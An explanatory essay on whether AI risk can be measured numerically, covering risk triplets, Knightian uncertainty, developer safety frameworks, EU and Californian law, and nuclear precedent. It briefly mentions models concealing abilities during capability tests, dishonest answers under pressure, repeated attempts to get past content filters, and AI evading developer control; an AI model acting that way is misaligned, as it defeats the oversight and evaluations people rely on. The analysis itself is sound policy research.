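# Can AI risk be measured in numbers across domains, or only described qualitatively?

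## What it means to measure a risk, and what the dispute is about

AI risk assessment means working out what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The companies that build the most capable AI models do this work, as do government institutes and academics. The EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments developers signed at a summit in Seoul all call for it. But they mostly leave the method open, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus among specialists on the best method.

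Assessors disagree in part about whether AI risk can be measured in numbers. Some want probabilities and amounts of harm, like those engineers calculate for nuclear reactors. Others hold that AI risks can only be described through words, scenarios and ranked categories, either because the field is too young or because nobody can put a cyberattack and a violated right on one scale. Whether the second group is right depends largely on how one defines risk.

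### Risk as a list of answers

The definition that AI risk researchers still cite is more than forty years old. When people ask about the risk of some course of action, argued Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they are really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the full set of triplets:

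$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. In AI the hazard is usually something a model can do, such as writing a convincing scam message in any language. Whether anybody loses money depends on who uses the model, whom they target and what the bank's checks catch.

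No one can list everything that could go wrong. Critics of an early reactor study said they worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. The longer the record, the tighter the estimate. As a rule of thumb, *T* years without an event rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*T* a year. Thirty years without an event therefore rule out rates above about one per decade. Six months is a long time in the life of an AI model, but it only rules out rates above about six events a year, which is too high a limit to be much use. The "other" category is also likely to be bigger for AI. As Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can yet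 do this for general-purpose systems that work in open-ended settings.

### What expected harm leaves out

People often shorten the definition to "risk is probability times consequence". Multiplying each scenario's damage by its probability and adding the results gives the expected harm. This is a useful summary, but it can make very different situations look the same. Suppose one activity kills exactly one person every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both have an expected harm of one death a year.

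| | Steady loss | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 1 death in a year | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a year | 0% | 0.1% |
| Most likely toll over ten years | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths over ten years | 0% | about 1% |

The second and third rows are points on what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, which gives, for every level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. The steady loss has the higher probability at low levels of damage and the rare disaster has the higher probability at high levels, so the two curves cross and neither risk is simply the bigger one. A town of 1,000 people could not ignore this difference, but an insurer that holds thousands of unrelated risks of both kinds perhaps could, because its losses will average out.

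A planner can force a ranking by weighting the damage. If the planner squares the number of deaths, because large disasters also destroy the institutions that would help survivors, the steady loss scores 1 and the rare disaster scores 1,000. Whether to square the deaths is a value judgment that the planner cannot settle by measuring either risk. Kaplan and Garrick allowed such conversions but warned that they discard a great deal of information.

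The two risks also differ in how easily an observer could detect a wrong estimate. A single year without a death refutes the steady-loss estimate. For the rare disaster, an observer would need about 3,000 years without one to reject "1 in 1,000" with 95 percent confidence. Many of the most serious AI risks, if they are real, are like the rare disaster.

Damage can also come in several kinds. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) gave the example of a fire with a likelihood of 0.01 percent that would cost $100,000, injure two people, pollute the surroundings and hurt the owner's reputation. All four kinds of damage belong in the *x* of the same triplet, and he concluded that risk "is not a number", nor even a curve. In the dispute about AI, showing that no single number captures a risk therefore does not show that numbers have no place in describing it.

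### One risk assessed in three ways

Criminals can use AI to write fraudulent messages or to imitate the voice of a relative. Suppose that an agency in some country wants to assess this risk for the coming year. (All the figures in the example are invented.)

A qualitative assessment describes likelihood and harm in words, without numbers. The agency might write that AI will significantly increase losses from impersonation fraud and that the risk is high. This names a scenario and a direction, and a clear fall in losses would count against it. But a rise of 5 percent and a rise of 500 percent are both arguably "significant", and nobody fixed the meaning beforehand. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite this same word as an example of wording that makes a prediction hard to refute, so observers learn little from it. They and Jackson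 and colleagues also say that laying out the steps from hazard to harm is valuable before anyone attaches a number. An agency that describes how the money leaves the victim's account may find the step at which a bank could stop it.

A semi-quantitative assessment uses ranked scores or broad numerical bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example the UK's National Risk Register, a grid on which the government places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. An agency might score a surge in AI-assisted fraud at 4 out of 5 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 25 to 75 percent, and at 3 out of 5 for impact, meaning extra losses of 100 million to 1 billion dollars. If the surge happens and causes 3 billion dollars in losses, the impact score was wrong, but losses of 110 million and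 950 million would both fit it. The likelihood score is harder to refute because it is compatible with what happens whether or not the surge comes. It can be tested only over a long run of scores. If the agency gives forty separate threats a 4 and only two of them happen, something is wrong with its scoring.

People also use scores in arithmetic that the bands do not support. If every step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, a threat that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact has the same expected harm as one that scores 3 for both, because it is two steps lower in likelihood and two steps higher in impact. But many organizations multiply the scores, which gives the first threat 5 and the second 9.

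To assess a risk quantitatively, with likelihood and harm in real units, the agency needs a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from hazard to harm to which it can attach numbers. Murray and colleagues build theirs from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if 2,000 criminal groups each make 5,000 attempts a year, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim 20,000 dollars, there are 10,000 successes and a baseline loss of 200 million dollars. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5 in 1,000, the loss rises to 600 million dollars. The difference of 400 million dollars is the uplift, the part of the loss that AI adds.

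The agency does not know any of these inputs exactly, so it gives each one a range. It then draws thousands of random values from the ranges and calculates the loss each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result might be a 90 percent probability that losses will fall between 250 million and 1.4 billion dollars. Murray and colleagues want AI risk assessments to end with statements like this.

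If losses turn out to be 210 million, they will fall outside the agency's 90 percent range. That alone would not prove the forecast wrong, since a sound 90 percent range should miss one time in ten. The agency can collect many such forecasts and check whether about nine in ten of its ranges contain the outcome. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. The agency can also examine its model to find which input was off, which it could not do if it had only rated the risk "high".

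Two difficulties remain even in this favourable case. First, the agency may know the total loss but not AI's share of it. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part, and that attacks without AI, the natural baseline, will become harder to find as criminals adopt it everywhere. Second, the multiplication above assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Touzet and colleagues point out that this fails for phishing, or fraud by deceptive message, because attackers learn from their first hundred failures. A model with fixed odds therefore understates the chance that they eventually get through.

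### Chance, ignorance and Knight's uncertainty

A range as wide as 250 million to 1.4 billion dollars reflects both chance and ignorance. The number of victims and the size of the largest theft would vary from year to year even if the agency knew the true success rate. Specialists call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. The agency also does not know the success rate, and this ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

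Kaplan and Garrick distinguish "frequency", which one would count over many trials, from "probability", which is a degree of confidence given the evidence. Suppose a person has a new coin and a badly bent one, and has never tossed either. They might give heads a 50 percent chance on the next toss of each. Over 10,000 tosses, though, they should be nearly sure that the new coin will come up heads about half the time, and should admit to a wide range for the bent one. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk includes this uncertainty by putting a probability on each possible frequency. An analyst might, for example, be 90 percent confident that losses above a billion dollars happen no more than once in twenty years. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* includes it by adding a fourth question to the original three: how certain is this knowledge?

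According to Touzet and colleagues, most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance. There is little past experience to draw on, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers train these systems on data instead of assembling them from parts whose function they understand. A system's good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

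We may sometimes know too little to have any basis for a probability. The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of this problem in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which distinguishes three situations. We can work out the chances for a fair die by reasoning alone, and we can estimate the chance of a fire by counting how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight called the first two situations "risk" and the third "uncertainty". Most writers on AI use "risk" for all three and call the third "Knightian uncertainty".

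Knight wrote that there are all gradations between the insured house and the unique decision, and that probably no judgment is entirely without a basis of comparison. He also insisted that business people form probabilities for unique decisions and act on them. AI risks are spread along his scale. Fraud is near the insured house, because there are millions of roughly similar attempts. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intent and people cannot stop or correct them, is at the unique-decision end or past it.

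Kaplan and Garrick are right that one can always state a probability, though Knight is also right that very little evidence may support it. Much of the argument about AI comes from treating these as rival claims. Kaplan and Garrick called it a misunderstanding to say that one cannot use probability for lack of data, since probability is what one uses when data are lacking. They added that two rational people with the same total background of evidence must arrive at the same figure. That is true of idealized reasoners, more or less by definition. Actual specialists on AI have different backgrounds and disagree about which past events are comparable, and where their figures lie far apart, the evidence they share evidently does not determine those figures.

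### Two objections and four questions

One objection to numbers is that the field is too young. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that for AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, there were no incidents to study and no statistics from which to estimate a frequency, and that mature methods could take decades to develop. He wanted developers to adopt rough safeguards at once and keep revising them rather than wait. He disclosed that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in it and in OpenAI. The reply to the objection is that a wide range shows how little is known more precisely than an adjective does, and that nuclear engineers made risk estimates before their own field had matured.

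The other objection is that no metric works across domains. Fraud costs money, an engineered pathogen kills people, and an unjust refusal of welfare wrongs a person in a way that can't be expressed in dollars or deaths. Jackson and colleagues, who favour numbers, accept that AI risks are more varied and less standardized than those of other industries. The reply is that Kaplan and Garrick's definition never required a single metric, since damage can have several components, each in its own unit, which decision-makers can weigh afterwards.

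Objections and replies in this dispute often address different points because people conflate four questions, and a "yes" to one settles little about the rest.

Anyone can put a number on a risk, as the invented fraud figures show. A stricter test of measurement is whether a second team following the same written method would get a similar number. That requires a scenario definite enough to split into steps, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

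Checking a risk estimate requires enough recorded outcomes to compare it with. When the whole event is too rare for that, analysts may still be able to test single steps, for instance by measuring how often people fall for an AI-written message. Even with a long record, the check may be poor. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper reported that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against past years.

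To compare a risk figure with figures from other domains, people need them to use the same units and cover the same period and population. They also need to know what evidence each one is based on. An estimate of "one percent a year" could come from ten million fraud attempts or from the opinions of ten specialists, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Another question is whether a number improves decisions. Kaplan and Garrick thought that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, only in combination with the costs and benefits of the available options, so a rough number may still be useful. If a safeguard costs 10 million dollars and prevents half of the fraud, it is worth buying whether the losses would be 600 million or 60 million, and a tenfold error doesn't change the decision. Even an accurate number is useless to someone who would act the same way at any plausible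 value. A bad number can be worse than none, because people tend to give figures more weight than the evidence behind them deserves. Touzet and colleagues warn about this bias even though they argue for quantification.

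## What developers' safety frameworks and the law measure now

Most of the leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a document that describes how they will decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on severe risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the companies could define those limits by what a model can do, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most of the companies defined them by what a model can do.

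A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards once tests show that a model has reached it. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The first is like a speed limit, and the second is like a limit on a driver's chance of killing someone. Drivers can read their speed on the dashboard, but not their chance of killing someone, which is what people care about.

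### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background.

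To set a threshold like this, a developer asks what stops people from causing the harm today, which here is mostly a lack of expertise, and what a model would have to do to remove that obstacle. Testers then measure the ability with questions and practical tasks. They try to get the model's best performance, since a determined attacker would do the same. If the model seems to have reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's include automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, checks on users who want an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find a way past the filters, and protection against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, which had shown high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, ran under these protections. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter ones.

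This procedure does not require anyone to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how many deaths would result. The threshold represents a judgment that the risk beyond it would be too high. It is also as vague as a forecast of "significant" fraud losses, because Anthropic does not specify how much help is significant.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers asked in the wrong way or because it concealed its ability. Developers can therefore be much surer that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't.

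Anthropic's policy included specific tests and a numerical safety margin until October 2024, when the company dropped them, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. It now writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will be decisive. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic wants the developer to make a strong argument for safety, more than to follow a fixed list of measures. Since February 2026, it has also separated the safeguards it plans to apply itself from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

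### What the numbers count

Developers use some numbers, and several of them concern AI research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, because such a model could soon lead to models with every other dangerous ability.

OpenAI's Critical threshold includes developing a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would cross its threshold. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a figure.

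Anthropic's threshold has two alternative conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit, the combined increase is ninefold. At twice the normal rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and the increase is 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the amount of work a company's researchers get done would not necessarily meet this condition, because twice the effort does not always bring twice the progress.

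Anthropic has kept one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of progress, but that figure is only as clear as the description of what must double, which took the company several attempts. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing two years of progress into one. Its log of policy changes records that readers could take this to mean either the output of researchers or the progress of AI, and in April the company specified the progress of AI. In July it considered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to that rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, yet the observed rate has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

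Other numbers measure how a model behaves. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a weapon. It also set a limit of 1 in 2 on the rate of dishonest answers in MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. These figures have the advantage that anyone with the same questions can check them, but they don't directly measure harm. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The MASK limit would allow a model to lie in 49 cases out of 100.

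A few developers also put numbers on harm. xAI, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, wants to prevent misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. By OpenAI's definition, a "severe harm" kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or does economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Both definitions specify the damage *x* in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet but not the probability *p*, and OpenAI does not state what chance of severe harm it would accept.

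| What the number counts | Example | What is missing from a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | xAI: fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | How many people ask, and what they can do with an answer |
| Pace of research | Anthropic: twice the normal rate of AI progress | Whether and how the faster progress leads to harm |
| Size of harm | OpenAI: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | How likely the harm is, and what likelihood is acceptable |

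Developers rarely explain why they give no probability of harm, but some come close. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, because it regards its thresholds for them as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large a safety margin it needed.

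All these reasons are versions of the objection that the field is too young. None of the three companies argues here that the harms are too different to measure. Cohere's reason is also an odd one for leaving a risk out, because poor evidence justifies a wide range for the likelihood, and a company that omits the risk acts as though the likelihood were zero.

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the summary of the first one gives four ratings in words, ranging from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but these ratings don't show how large the increase was.

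### Scores for risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary treatment. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, two others reviewed it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. The weighted totals run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

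One group of criteria deals with risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. The scorers checked whether each company stated a tolerance, at least in words, for each kind of risk, and whether that tolerance combined probability with severity. They also checked whether the company had sought outside or public guidance in setting it and had justified any departure from industry norms. Meta scored highest on this group with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

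Most developers describe, at least in part, what they are trying to prevent. On the criterion for a tolerance stated in words, Meta scored 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to avoid in each domain, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or more. The companies' combined scores are low mostly because of the other criteria. No company stated a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta received 10 percent on that criterion just for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. Hardly any company described how it had arrived at its tolerance or whom it had consulted.

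The scorers have a stake in quantitative risk models, because two of the six authors, Murray and Papadatos, also worked on the papers by Murray and colleagues and by Touzet and colleagues that argue for such models. A company that thinks these numbers are meaningless will lose points for leaving them out, so we can't tell from a low score whether it could have produced good ones. The team also scored what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do.

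Stelling and colleagues calculated how a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion. It would get 75 percent on governance, which includes boards, audits and whistleblower protection, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that developers could borrow good governance from banks and airlines now, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This fits the view that the numbers are missing because the field is too young.

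Immaturity can't be the whole explanation, because some companies had more specific thresholds and removed them. Google DeepMind dropped its twofold example. xAI included capability thresholds in a draft in February 2025, released Grok 4 in July with cyber abilities that exceeded the draft's limits, and left the thresholds out of the final version in August. xAI did not explain the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting badly set limits or relaxing its standards.

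The scoring is an attempt to turn documents into numbers, so it matters whether a second team would get similar results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The two measured different things, since AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, but someone who saw only the percentages might think they had graded the same thing and disagreed.

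### Limits on risk, and why to wait before deciding by them

Many other industries have explicit risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An equivalent rule for AI might be that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

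Koessler and colleagues see several benefits in such a limit. A company that has to state it in advance cannot decide after the tests that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A common standard for different dangers also lets the company spend its safety budget where the money reduces risk most. Society has a say in the limit too, at least if regulators set it, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. Engineers also stay free to find better safeguards, because the rule sets a level of risk instead of requiring a particular filter that may become outdated.

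Their main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also note that general-purpose models have many uses, good and bad, and that a company facing a strict limit has an incentive to produce an artificially low estimate. Somebody must also decide how much benefit justifies how much harm, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these, because measurement can't answer those questions.

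They therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.1 extra successful attacks of a certain kind a year, or one every ten years. Suppose also that *n* groups attempt such an attack each year, that each succeeds with probability *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, and that safeguards leave a fraction *f* of the groups able to use the model for this purpose. The limit then requires

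$$n \cdot f \cdot (p_1 - p_0) \le 0.1$$

If there are 200 groups, their success rate without AI is 1 in 10,000, and there are no safeguards (*f* = 1), then *p*₁ can be at most 6 in 10,000. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it makes success six times as likely, and testers can try to find out whether a model does this. If safeguards keep out nine groups in ten, the model could make success 51 times as likely before the risk exceeded the limit. The calculation gives a reason for setting the threshold at a particular level and shows how effective the safeguards must be.

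The limit also depends on the number of groups, which nobody has counted, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. If there are really 2,000 groups, the limit without safeguards falls from a sixfold increase to a 1.5-fold increase. This is why Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the choice of capability threshold without determining it. They say risk thresholds should play a more direct part if estimates become more reliable.

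Their advice depends on capabilities being easier to measure than risk, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research that applied at the time. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A company that bases its decisions on capability thresholds may therefore be relying on judgment about as much as one that uses a rough estimate of risk. This is not a reason to prefer risk estimates, because they need capability as an input.

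### The demand for published probabilities

Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to publish their estimates now, however rough. They made their critique in a series of essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The essays don't necessarily represent MIRI's views. They reviewed five frameworks that developers issued between December 2023 and March 2025, most of which have since changed. None included a process for estimating probabilities.

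They ask each developer to estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm, and how much risk it is willing to leave in place. They also ask it to explain how it arrived at each figure. They argue that good engineering requires putting a number on uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and they point to NASA, which often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

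Their argument rests on the idea that a decision to go ahead implies a probability. Suppose a company believes that its next model will bring benefits worth 50 billion dollars and that the catastrophe it fears would cost 50 trillion. If it releases the model because the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm, it must think that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. (These figures are invented too.) Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test", but did not give the estimates a reader would need to check this. Even if a company disclosed its estimates of the benefits and the cost of the catastrophe, an outsider could work out only an upper limit on the chance it assigns to catastrophe. The company in the example might believe that the chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion.

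Collman and colleagues object most strongly to how frameworks handle dangers that nobody understands well. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left it out of the commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer could justify leaving persuasion out by claiming that its risk of catastrophe is below a stated percentage, but not by citing a lack of understanding. They want the total risk estimate to include dangers that no one has thought of, like Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", but they do not explain how a developer should estimate them. Any record of harmless operation comes from earlier, weaker models, so almost any figure would reflect the developer's general view of AI.

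Collman and colleagues believe that developers have strong commercial reasons to avoid an honest assessment, and they expect that one would show the risk to be unacceptable. But a company with those reasons can publish a dishonest number as easily as it can publish none, a problem that Koessler and colleagues raise as an argument against strict risk thresholds. Collman and colleagues could reply that a false number is easier to attack than a vague phrase, and a 2026 dispute suggests that they are partly right. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined Anthropic's rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, and it pointed to evidence that had appeared since. Outsiders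 can therefore challenge a verbal rating, but they cannot show how far apart the two sides are, because "very low" might mean 1 in 100 to one of them and 1 in 100,000 to the other.

Koessler and colleagues could accept most of this, since a company can publish an estimate without basing its decisions on it, and they encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. They and Collman and colleagues disagree mainly about what should happen when the estimate is poor. Koessler and colleagues would have the company rely mainly on what it can test. Under that approach, a danger that nobody can test for tends to have no threshold, and development continues. Collman and colleagues would count the ignorance as part of the risk, so a company unable to show that the danger is small would have to stop or explain why it is going ahead. A better estimate would help in choosing between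 these approaches, but people who agree on every probability could still choose differently, because the choice also depends on how much harm they think is possible and how much they would lose by waiting.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Koessler and colleagues think a threshold like this is useful only as a first filter, because computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect indicator of risk. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

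The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Signatories of the Code must model each systemic risk they identify, starting from scenarios of how the harm could come about (Measure 3.3), and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). They may express the estimate in numbers, in bands or in words. The Code's examples include a single rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and one that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. All three of the invented assessments of AI fraud would be acceptable, at least in form.

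Measure 4.1 covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Including a model's tendencies or estimates of risk in the definition is optional. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify why their criteria keep the risk acceptable.

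European regulators thus require companies to measure capabilities but leave measuring harm optional. Koessler and colleagues recommended something similar, except that they wanted companies to set a risk threshold first and use it to decide where the capability threshold belongs. A signatory of the Code can set its tiers and defend them in words without stating the probability of harm they correspond to. This could change over time, because signatories must use methods of modelling and estimation that are at least state of the art. If quantitative models such as those of Murray and colleagues come to count as state of the art, a rating of "moderate" might no longer be enough.

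California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds of harm and requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage that risk. The law covers the foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

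These figures determine which events a developer has to consider, but they don't limit how probable those events may be. Like OpenAI and xAI, the legislators put a number on the damage but described likelihood only in words, as "foreseeable and material". A developer can comply by describing its thresholds and following its own procedures, whether it thinks the chance of such an incident is 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

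The damage must also come from a "single incident." One attack that destroyed 1.1 billion dollars' worth of equipment would exceed the limit. If criminals used AI to steal 20,000 dollars from each of 150,000 people, the losses would total 3 billion dollars, but a court would probably treat them as many separate crimes. Legislators chose to regulate sudden disasters, so their measure will miss harm that accumulates in small amounts.

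The law, however, shows that regulation can use two units of harm at once. Legislators did not need to decide how many dollars a life is worth, because meeting either condition is enough. Dividing the law's billion dollars by its 50 people gives $20 million per person. The same calculation gives $10 million for xAI's limits and roughly $100 million for OpenAI's. Probably nobody at either company or in the legislature meant to state such a price. Anthropic declines to use a fixed number in its voluntary policy. It describes catastrophic risks as those of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses the statutory figures in separate documents.

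A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to a million dollars per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments. If a company promises that its safeguards will stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and they stop 97 percent, it has plainly broken its commitment, but it would be much harder to fine if it had only promised "appropriate" safeguards.

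## Nuclear reactors: risk estimates made before the field was mature

Cohere, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all explained gaps in their frameworks by saying that the science is immature, and they have a case. Karnofsky points out that estimating the risk of AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons would require knowing which steps of weapons production AI can help with, how much it helps each kind of attacker, how to recognise a model that gives such help and which safeguards would stop it. The worry is mostly about models that don't exist yet, so assessors can't observe them, and by the time they can, the danger may already be large. Models also change so fast that a careful study may describe a system nobody uses any more. And people tend to drop the caveats when they pass on a rough figure.

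Karnofsky thinks that maturity could be decades away, but he doesn't want either AI development or regulation to wait for it. He compares the rough safeguards he proposes to the first version of a software product, which a company improves once it is in use. He suggests that critics judge a framework less by its rigor than by whether the company revises it often, lists the open questions and eventually resolves them. He was writing about safeguards triggered by capabilities, not about probabilities, but his reasoning also counts against waiting to estimate risk in numbers, because if a method needs decades of correction, people should start correcting it early.

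Estimating risk early only works if people can find out what is wrong with a bad first estimate. American nuclear engineers also had to decide, in the early 1970s, whether to put numbers on risk before their field was mature, and enough time has passed to see how that turned out.

### Reactor safety without probabilities

For about two decades, engineers made the case for reactor safety without relying on estimates of how often accidents would happen. They designed each plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents, added generous safety margins and put several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public. The last barrier was the containment, a sealed building around the reactor. If it held, even the worst accident would harm nobody outside, so the frequency of such accidents did not matter.

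This argument failed in 1966, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) by Wellock, the historian of the US nuclear regulator. Experts reviewing plans for larger reactors realised that a molten core might breach the containment. From then on, engineers had to argue that a disaster was possible but extremely unlikely, which is a claim about probability.

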